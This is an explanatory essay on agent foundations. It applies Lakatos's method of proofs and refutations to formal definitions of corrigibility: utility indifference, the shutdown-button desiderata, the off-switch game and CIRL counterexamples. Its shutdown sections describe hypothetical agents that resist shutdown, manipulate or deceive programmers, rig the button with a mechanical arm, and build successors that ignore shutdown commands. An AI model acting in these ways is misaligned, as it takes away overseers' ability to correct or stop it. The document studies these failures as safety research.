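# How Counterexamples Changed the Formal Definitions of Agent Foundations

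## How a counterexample can change a definition

Agent foundations is a field of research, partly mathematics and partly philosophy, on what agents are and how an ideal agent would reason and decide. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a chess program or a future artificial intelligence. Much of the work is motivated by concern about advanced AI. Researchers want to say exactly what it would take for a machine to accept correction from its makers, to hold sensible beliefs about mathematics it has not yet worked out, or to trust a successor it has built. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces many of the difficulties to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The usual models treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside by pressing buttons and can hold the whole game in mind.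 A real agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same stuff, and can reason about itself and change itself. Familiar definitions of choice and belief assume that the agent is separate from its world, and they stop working when it is not.

This is one reason the field begins from definitions. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay on why the work looks like neither mathematics nor science, gives another. Altair argues that what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of, so the methods are almost entirely mathematical, but nobody is yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. His model is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which settled what computation is, apparently without experiments. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter objects that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive notion with a neat formal counterpart, and that theories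 can be tested on people and present-day AI systems. Researchers who work without experiments mostly use counterexamples to find out that a definition is wrong. They first list desiderata, the properties a definition should have, before anyone knows whether any definition has them. Someone then proposes a definition, and it changes when someone finds a case in which it goes wrong.

### Euler's formula and the picture frame

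In the classic account of this process, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined students arguing over a formula that Leonhard Euler had noticed in 1750. The formula concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and straight edges. The conjecture is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

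The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. It treats the polyhedron as hollow and made of thin rubber, so that once one face is cut out, the rest can be stretched flat on the blackboard. Because one face is missing, the flat network should satisfy V − E + F = 1; for the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The teacher next draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex, so the total is again unchanged. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as the proof requires.

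A pupil objects to the last step because removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes no edge or vertex. Lakatos called this a local counterexample, meaning that it refutes a step of the proof (a lemma) while the conjecture still holds for the cube. The teacher adds a rule that triangles must be removed from the boundary. The pupil then finds an order of removal that follows the rule but still breaks the network into two pieces, so the teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists.

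Other cases are global counterexamples, meaning that they refute the conjecture itself. A cube with a cubic hollow inside it has the vertices, edges and faces of two cubes, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame made of four beams with slanted joints has 16 vertices (four at each corner), 32 edges (four long ones on each beam and four short ones at each joint) and 16 faces (four on each beam), so 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. These are also local counterexamples. The frame will not lie flat after a face is removed, because a rubber frame inflates into a ring rather than a ball.

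| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | What goes wrong in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Nothing, with the triangles in a suitable order |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | It will not stretch flat |
| Picture frame with slanted joints | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | It will not stretch flat |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | It will not stretch flat |
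| Small cube standing on a large one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | A diagonal fails to divide a face |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | An assumption that nobody had stated |

One pupil wants to give up the conjecture and start again. Another, Delta, refuses to accept the counterexamples. He says the hollow cube is not a polyhedron because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. When a classmate produces two tetrahedra that share an edge, Delta says that exactly two polygons must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that every point in space lie on at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Lakatos called this monster-barring, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières actually used the same manoeuvres, including the cutting plane, in 1890.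 A classmate suggests that Delta simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. The formula would then be true by definition, and nobody would learn anything from it. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, asks why the monster-barrer didn't give the longer definition at the start if he always meant it, and what assurance there is that it will exclude the next counterexample.

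Exception-barring is more modest. Someone using this method admits that the conjecture is false as stated and limits it to, say, convex polyhedra or polyhedra without hollows or tunnels, in order to leave out the known exceptions. The restriction may exclude too little. The small cube standing on the large one has neither hollow nor tunnel and still gives 3. The restriction may also exclude polyhedra that satisfy the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. This is the picture frame without its slanted joints, so the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. Removing the joints takes eight edges and six faces out of the count, so 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 and the formula holds despite the tunnel.

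Lakatos's teacher recommends lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and adding that step to the theorem as a condition. The frame breaks the stretching step, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra. The small cube on the large one is simple, but the large cube's top face is now a ring, and a diagonal from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. So the theorem gains a second condition, that every face be "simply connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two. In the general form given by the philosopher Gregory Currie, a conjecture that all P are Q becomes a theorem that all P′ are Q, where P′ combines the conditions on which the proof depends.

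Even then, a counterexample may satisfy every stated condition. A cylinder has three faces (top, bottom and jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 1. If the bottom is removed, the rest can be stretched flat. The faces also pass the test for simple connection, because a face without vertices has no diagonals, and any claim about all of its diagonals is vacuously true. The class then has to state lemmas it had been using implicitly, such as that every face has at least one diagonal. The pupils also argue, reasonably, about whether a cylinder should count as a polyhedron.

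"Simple" and "simply connected" are proof-generated concepts, which means they came from asking what the proof needs. Nobody would have thought to define them by looking at crystals. They are narrower than the old idea of a polyhedron because they exclude picture frames, but also wider because they include a globe with a political map drawn on it, provided that no country surrounds another. One of Lakatos's pupils insists that the theorem is no longer about polyhedra in the old sense. Late in the dialogue, the class reaches a formula that also covers the excluded cases. It starts from 2, subtracts 2 for each tunnel and adds 1 for each hole in a face. This gives the counted values of 0 for the frame, 3 for the stacked cubes and 2 for the drilled cube.

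Scholars dispute how far the pattern extends. Lakatos acknowledged that his dialogue tidied up the history and that the real history was in the footnotes. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, grants that the formula led to a property worth naming, that of being a sphere if one ignores bending and stretching. But Corfield doubts that much of mathematics grows by this method, and finds no account in Lakatos of how concepts change once a theory has axioms. Lakatos's vocabulary is useful even if one does not accept his general thesis about how mathematics grows.

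### Expected utility, provability and Löb's theorem

Definitions of agents use some mathematics of their own. The commonest ingredient is expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

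For an agent that cares only about money, a ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is worth 0.3 × $10 = $3, so the agent should prefer $5 for certain. Demski and Garrabrant note that this kind of calculation can fail for an agent that knows itself well. It uses P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). If the agent is certain it will not take action a, both probabilities are 0, and 0/0 is undefined.

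Many of the field's agents reason by proof. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a sentence is provable in the theory if it can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and a program can check the proof line by line. Sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, so "there is a proof of P" is itself a statement about numbers and can be expressed in the theory. Logicians write it □P. Being provable is different from being true, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent theory of this sort leaves some true sentences unproved.

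It is tempting to suppose that such a theory could at least vouch for itself, by proving □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for any P whatever. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If a theory proves □P → P, then it proves P. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

The theory proves □P → P, which says that P is true if it is provable, only when it already proves P. For example, a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, since □P → P holds for that sentence by construction.

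Gödel's techniques allow one to construct a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If the theory proves S, it also proves □S → P. It can check the proof of S, so it proves □S, and therefore P. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P. If we assume that it also proves □P → P, then it proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. The theory therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and P follows.

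### Three things that go by the name of counterexample

People in agent foundations use the word "counterexample" for situations that call for different responses. The simplest is a refuted theorem, where someone claims that everything meeting certain conditions has a certain property, and someone else finds a thing that meets the conditions but lacks the property. The picture frame refuted Euler's conjecture about polyhedra in this way. Once both sides agree on what the terms mean, nobody can keep the claim as it was. They can respond in the ways Lakatos described, by withdrawing the claim, limiting it, or finding the faulty lemma and making it a condition of the theorem. If the counterexample is only local, meaning that it refutes a step in the proof but not the theorem, the theorem may still be true and just need another proof.

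A counterexample can also offend an intuition, when a definition works exactly as written but the result looks wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This seems a reasonable way to write down "choose what provably pays better". Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P were provable, an agent with enough time would find the proof and take the five. P would then be true. Its first half would hold because the agent gets 5, and its second half because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's theory can prove that if P is provable then P is true (□P → P), so by Löb's theorem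 P is provable, and the agent takes the five.

This case casts doubt on the claim, usually unstated, that the definition captures what people meant by a sensible choice. It does not refute any theorem. Every sentence the agent proved is true, and the agent followed its definition exactly. The only evidence against the claim is a judgement about the case. The definition and the judgement conflict, and logic alone does not determine which one should be revised.

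Lakatos saw the same freedom to choose a definition in the history of polyhedra. Near the end of the dialogue, a pupil called Pi reconsiders the criticism of Delta. Pi argues that the early geometers never had picture frames in mind, and that their definition of a polyhedron as a solid with polygonal faces happened to be wider than their concept. The critics stretched the concept to fit the definition, while Delta's ever longer definitions kept the old meaning. Pi concludes that one may keep the old language, in which an awkward case is not a counterexample, or change the language and accept it as one. Science often changes the language, even when the result conflicts with ordinary judgement. For example, it does not class whales as fish, and a physicist may class glass as a liquid.

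A counterexample to a definition of agency can also be answered by giving up the intuition behind it. Suppose that two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect, and that each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A definition of rational choice that recommends defection will seem wrong to anyone who thinks the program in effect chooses for both copies. Its defender can reply that an agent controls only its own act, and that the intuition is confused. Demski and Garrabrant call such problems contentious, and the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. Giving up the intuition is defensible here, but much less attractive in the case of the two bills, where the agent cares only about money and ends up with less of it. Little is lost by dropping an intuition that only reflects a habit of classification, but if the intuition records what the designers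 wanted the machine to do, dropping it leaves them without a definition of what they set out to build.

An impossibility proof shows that several requirements, each reasonable alone, cannot hold together. Suppose that an agent reasons in a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, and that its designers want it to trust a successor that acts on proofs in the same theory. A natural way to formalize this trust is to require that the agent can prove □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and its theory would be inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. Because the proof doesn't depend on an odd case that the designers could exclude, they must drop or weaken one of their requirements, or look in the proof for an assumption they can do without, such as the assumption that trusting a successor means proving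 that its theory is never wrong.

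## Utility functions for a shutdown button, 2010 to 2015

An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no instinct for survival. If its utility function counts paperclips, it expects fewer paperclips if someone turns it off, so it prefers plans in which nobody can. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets the people who made it correct it and shut it down, or helps them do so. In the earliest formal work on corrigibility, researchers kept expected utility and looked for a utility function that would remove the agent's reason to resist.

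### The detonator

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A capable AI would gain control of the explosives or the person before misbehaving. Armstrong suggested making the AI indifferent to the explosion. It might still defect, but it would have no reason to gain control of either first, so the person could still use the detonator. According to Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference*, this was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility.

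Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a small example. The AI can cooperate, defect after taking control of the observer, or defect and leave the observer alone. Taking control complicates the plan, which raises the chance of ordinary failure from 1 percent to 2 percent. Suppose the AI values successful defection at 1 and failure or destruction at 0. If the explosives are almost certain to work, defecting is worth 0.98 with control of the observer and almost nothing without it. But if the AI values destruction as highly as success, leaving the observer alone is worth 0.99 and becomes the better plan.

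It would be no use setting those two utilities equal by hand. That would require knowing what counts as defection and how much the AI values it, and anyone who knew that would simply make defection worthless. Armstrong instead attached the correction to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, wired between the detonator and the explosives. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they don't. The designers make X = 1 overwhelmingly likely. Now take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment of X. Let E₁ be those in which X = 1 and E₀ those in which X = 0, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the AI's expected utility in each. The new utility function v leaves the worlds in E₀ as they were, and for each world ω in E₁ it sets

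v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If the AI expects a utility of 100 when the explosives fail and 3 when they work, every world in which they work gains 97, which makes the two averages equal. Armstrong proved that an AI with utility v makes the same decisions before X regardless of the probability that X = 1. It behaves as if the explosives were sure to fail, although it knows that they will almost certainly work.

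Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gave two reasons not to make an AI falsely believe that nobody will ever push the button. That idea is complicated to define in basic terms, and planting a falsehood in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Changing the AI's values instead leaves its beliefs accurate.

Indifference gives only modest protection. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the AI would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways to shut it down, and Armstrong agreed that the explosives were not an ideal example. He noted in the 2015 paper that an indifferent AI has no reason to look after the button and might take the apparatus apart if it needed the materials.

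### Five desiderata

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and required more than indifference. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it with Armstrong. They informally described a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. They didn't expect anyone to fit a real machine with such a button. They chose shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction and simple enough to formalize.

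Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁, then makes an observation, o, and then takes a second action, a₂. The observation includes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it may include other things. The agent assigns a probability to each possible observation given each first action, and it chooses both actions to maximize the expectation of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂).

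The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
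4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Researchers still use this list of five conditions, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as the definition of corrigibility. The list has no separate condition for the informal requirement that the agent repair broken safety measures, so an agent could meet all five and still let its shutdown button break.

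Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious approaches before trying to combine the functions. One is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, in the hope that it will treat human objections as information. In their example, the agent's goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and it has to learn the details. The programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because the programmers' mistake is in the agent's learning rule, which the agent is not uncertain about.

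Armstrong's 2015 paper adds a different problem. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or that it ought to kill people, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it predicts they will say cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and get a utility of 1 by baking one. If it stays unsure, causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. To prevent this, Armstrong required that no action change the probability the agent expects to assign to any utility function, even given some further fact. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to build such an agent, and went back to indifference.

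The other approach is to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, and so on. Soares and colleagues objected that the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that fell outside the definition of "deception". They thought it a mistake to build a machine that ran this search, even if the search were likely to fail. They compared the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted the agent never to have the incentive to mislead, so making it unable to act on that incentive was not enough.

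### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose that U_S gives the agent a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down after a press, and something lower for carrying on. Among the agent's first actions is a default, worth 10 under U_N if no press follows, with a 0.5 chance of a press. Another action is worth only 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, perhaps because it involves deceiving the programmers. The expected utilities are

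default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c
preventing the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c.

With c = 0, the default is worth 5 and prevention is worth 8.1, so the agent gives up a unit of normal utility to keep its button from being pressed. With c = 10, the default is worth 10 and prevention 9.1, so the agent takes the default. The two are equal at c = 7.75. This is an example of the paper's Theorem 1, which proves that for any action that lowers the chance of a press at some loss of normal utility, there is a payoff below which the agent prefers that action to the default.

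Raising c creates the opposite problem. If there is a third action, also worth 9, that raises the chance of a press to 0.9, it becomes better than the default once c exceeds 10.25, as Theorem 2 predicts.

| Payoff c for shutting down | Default | Preventing the press | Causing the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Prevents the press |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Takes the default |
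| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Causes the press |

An agent that wants to be shut down, as in the last row, would not resist being turned off, but it could still be dangerous. Soares and colleagues pointed out that if such an agent cannot reach its own button, it might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

When c is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent behaves well, but only because manipulation lowers its utility by a whole unit. If the manipulative actions were worth 9.9 instead of 9, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss from manipulation approaches zero, the only safe value is c = 10, which is exactly what the agent could get if the button were not pressed. The same reasoning applies outside shutdown. The essay *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* illustrates it with a gambler who will receive the contents of one of two boxes, each holding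 $100. The gambler has no reason to pay for better odds on the red box. If raising the chance of getting it to 75 percent means taking $10 out of the blue box, the expected winnings fall to $97.50.

In the toy model, the programmers can set c to the highest normal utility available. In practice, they would have to know that figure when they built the agent, and it would have to stay constant. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that at first values carrying on and shutting down equally, then wins the lottery. Carrying on is now worth much more than shutting down, so the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a large loss, it would have a reason to get the button pressed.

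### A payoff that adjusts itself

Utility indifference makes the payoff move with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues adapted from Armstrong, U equals U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a₁) if there is one. The correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button after action a₁. It removes the incentive to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects from U_S if someone does press the button, which removes the incentive to cause a press. In the numerical example, the default action yields 10 without a press and c + (10 − c), which is also 10, with one. The two manipulative actions yield 9 in either case. The agent therefore prefers the default, 10 to 9, whatever c is and however much the other actions change the chance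 of a press.

The correction f is well defined, even though it is part of U and depends on what the agent will do after a press, which itself depends on U. By the time the agent chooses a₂, it has already taken a₁, so f(a₁) is a constant that adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the a₂ that maximizes U_S, and f can be calculated from that choice. This also proves Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press acts as a U_S-maximizer. That satisfies the first desideratum.

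Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Since the expected utility after a press equals the expected utility without one, the probability of a press drops out of the calculation, leaving

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The agent therefore takes whichever first action has the highest normal utility, assuming no press occurs. It will not give up any of this utility to change the chance of a press. By Theorem 5, until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is sure nobody will press it, and if nobody does, it continues to behave like a U_N-maximizer. On a natural reading, this also satisfies the programmers' fifth desideratum. The second and third also seem to be satisfied, since the theorem rules out the kind of manipulation that made the fixed payoff fail.

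### Successors without a button

Soares and colleagues then described an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could include a command that safely halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose U_N assigns 10 to software without the command and 9.99 to software with it, because the command takes a little longer to write. Suppose also that, once the button is pressed, U_S assigns 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps running.

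The correction cancels the penalty of 1,000. For the careless software it is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after a press the agent receives −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the careful software the correction is 9.99, and the agent receives 9.99. The agent therefore does better with the careless software, with or without a press. Theorem 6 states the general result: the agent prefers whichever action is better under U_N, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is under U_S. The agent won't do even a little work to ensure that the things it builds, or its own rewritten code, will still shut down, so the fourth desideratum fails completely.

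Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign. The correction subtracts what the agent expects under U_S, so anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the compensation. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* illustrates this by returning to its casino example. A player must divide $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin flip will decide which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the amount in the blue box to match the red one, so the player puts all the money in the red box. Similarly, an AI that coordinates drones has no incentive to spend effort making sure that they can land before it shuts down, because the correction compensates it for a worse outcome after the button is pressed.

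A commenter anticipated this problem in an early discussion of Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, guessing that the hard part would be getting the AI to extend the disabling mechanism to its successors. The reply was that an AI indifferent to destruction would build its successors the same way, since it had no reason to want them to care. That reasoning holds only if building them that way has no downside for the AI. Armstrong was more careful in the report, where he thought it evident that an AI would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another but warned that this was not automatically true.

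Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's original design escaped the failure but made the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. For example, an agent that behaves as if the random event will block the shutdown signal will bet heavily on that outcome, though it has almost no chance of happening. A footnote in Armstrong's own paper for the same workshop lists further problems with the indifference approach, including that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values and might create subagents without it. He suggested that a small change might resolve these problems, but did not give one. In the paper's main theorem, the agent also maximizes its current utility function until the moment of change, so it can make few sacrifices for what comes after. Neither version clearly solves the successor problem.

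### The coin and the arm

The other failure needs only a coin. The agent gets 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can simply watch the coin, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, a press tells it nothing about the coin, and its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Heads is therefore certain given no press, and the formula in Theorem 4 gives an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but then the arm presses the button and the correction term gives the agent the 10 it would have expected without a press.

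Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, although it seemed to forbid manipulating the button. Under the theorem, the agent will not give up normal utility to change the chance of a press, but normal utility is calculated assuming that no press occurs. Calculated that way, the arm raises normal utility from 5 to 10, so the agent has a reason to use it. The theorem is true, but it rules out only manipulation that lowers normal utility under this assumption.

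Soares and colleagues described some worse cases. The agent could take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that the programmers would press it. It would also have a reason to change the programmers to prevent shutdown if they were likely to shut it down on hearing something that it regarded as very good news.

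This counterexample was older than the formula it refuted. A reader had raised it in the comments on Armstrong's blog post, proposing to buy a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning and to die if it lost. Being indifferent to death, the reader would value this plan as highly as a win. Armstrong answered that the indifference in his proposal applied to the random event X and compared only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time X happens, the ticket has already lost, so the agent gets the value of losing whether or not the explosives work. The reader agreed after some argument.

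The 2015 formula has no such protection. It compares all the worlds where the button is pressed with all the worlds where it isn't, and the agent can influence which worlds fall into which group. In Lakatos's terms, the original argument relied on the condition that the event be independent of what came before it. The simplified definition dropped that condition, so the old counterexample applied again.

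Arbital describes a related proposal that fails in much the same way. Instead of compensating the agent, it gives U_N without a press a fixed weight of 0.75 and U_S with a press a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. In the counterexample, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, which is very bad under U_N. The AI takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in worlds without a press, so the term with the larger weight improves even though the asteroid's course is unaffected.

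Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable. They compared it to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis had criticized that theory as an irrational policy of managing the news. An agent could perhaps ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is probably true given that nobody has. It would then not consider the coin more likely to land heads, and it would gain nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues left the details for later work.

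### Two desiderata in conflict

They were less hopeful about solving the successor problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to indifference. The difficulty also follows from the desiderata themselves if the fifth is read strictly, to mean that the agent must act exactly as a U_N-maximizer would until the button is pressed. Such an agent takes any action that is slightly better under U_N, even if the action destroys its ability to shut down. The fourth desideratum requires it to refuse some of those actions, so no choice of the correction term f can satisfy both. On this strict reading, Theorem 6 is close to an impossibility proof.

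One of the two requirements must therefore be relaxed, but Soares and colleagues do not decide which. They asked what "otherwise" should mean in the fifth desideratum, and how much time and effort an agent ought to spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. Under indifference, the agent would spend none. An agent that spent whatever it took would be no better, because it might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. The right amount is presumably somewhere in between, but the desiderata give no way to find it.

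Even a perfect way of combining the functions would leave U_S undefined. A program that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world can shut down by saving its state and cutting the power. Shutdown is harder to specify for an agent halfway through putting up a building. If it drops control of the machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles everything it has started, part of it must keep running for hours or days.

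*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) concludes that the shutdown problem remains open, and that it is not even clear which behaviour a solution should encourage. Soares et al. thought that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and that later solutions might have to give up utility maximization altogether, though they couldn't say what would replace it. Some later researchers rewrote the desiderata. Others changed which outcomes the agent has preferences between, as Thornley did in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025).

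## Corrigibility redefined after 2015

Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make an agent with its own goal tolerate a shutdown button. Later researchers changed the agent's goal, its preferences or the list of desiderata, so they often answered slightly different questions.

### Asking someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to maximize the human's utility, but which is not told exactly what the human wants. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It moves first, and can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

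Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows the plan's value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

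Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan worth U go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. In the example, Δ is 4. The argument is the same as for the value of information in general: a free observation never makes a decision worse on average.

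The result depends on the press giving the robot information about U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two. The robot could then be indifferent at best, as in the 2015 work.

Whether the robot should wait also depends on the human's competence. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting at once only if ε is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 has nothing to gain by asking, and it will bypass a human who makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

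In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that this choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities with a learned model. If the human is imperfect, the robot keeps its off switch only when it is uncertain about those utilities.

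Under the 2015 desiderata, an agent shuts down because someone has pressed the button, whereas in the off-switch game it shuts down because it takes the press as evidence that its plan is bad. Once the agent in the game has learned all it can about what the human wants, it no longer has that reason to obey.

### A sign error

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent's uncertainty might not cover the mistake its programmers had made. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turned the objection into a series of numerical counterexamples. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does.)

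In Carey's first scenario, the human's preferences depend on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the human. The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 0.1 chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus in the robot's reward formula. The robot's model doesn't account for this possibility.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
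|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Better communication doesn't help, because a faulty robot that learns that θ is 1 values the risky action even more. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5 percent of cases, which contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, they would add only 1.9, for a total of −0.6, so the human does worse on average than with no robot.

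Carey then put a shutdown button between the risky action and its consequences. The faulty robot still expects a positive reward from continuing, so it ignores the button and the loss is the same as before. But if the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

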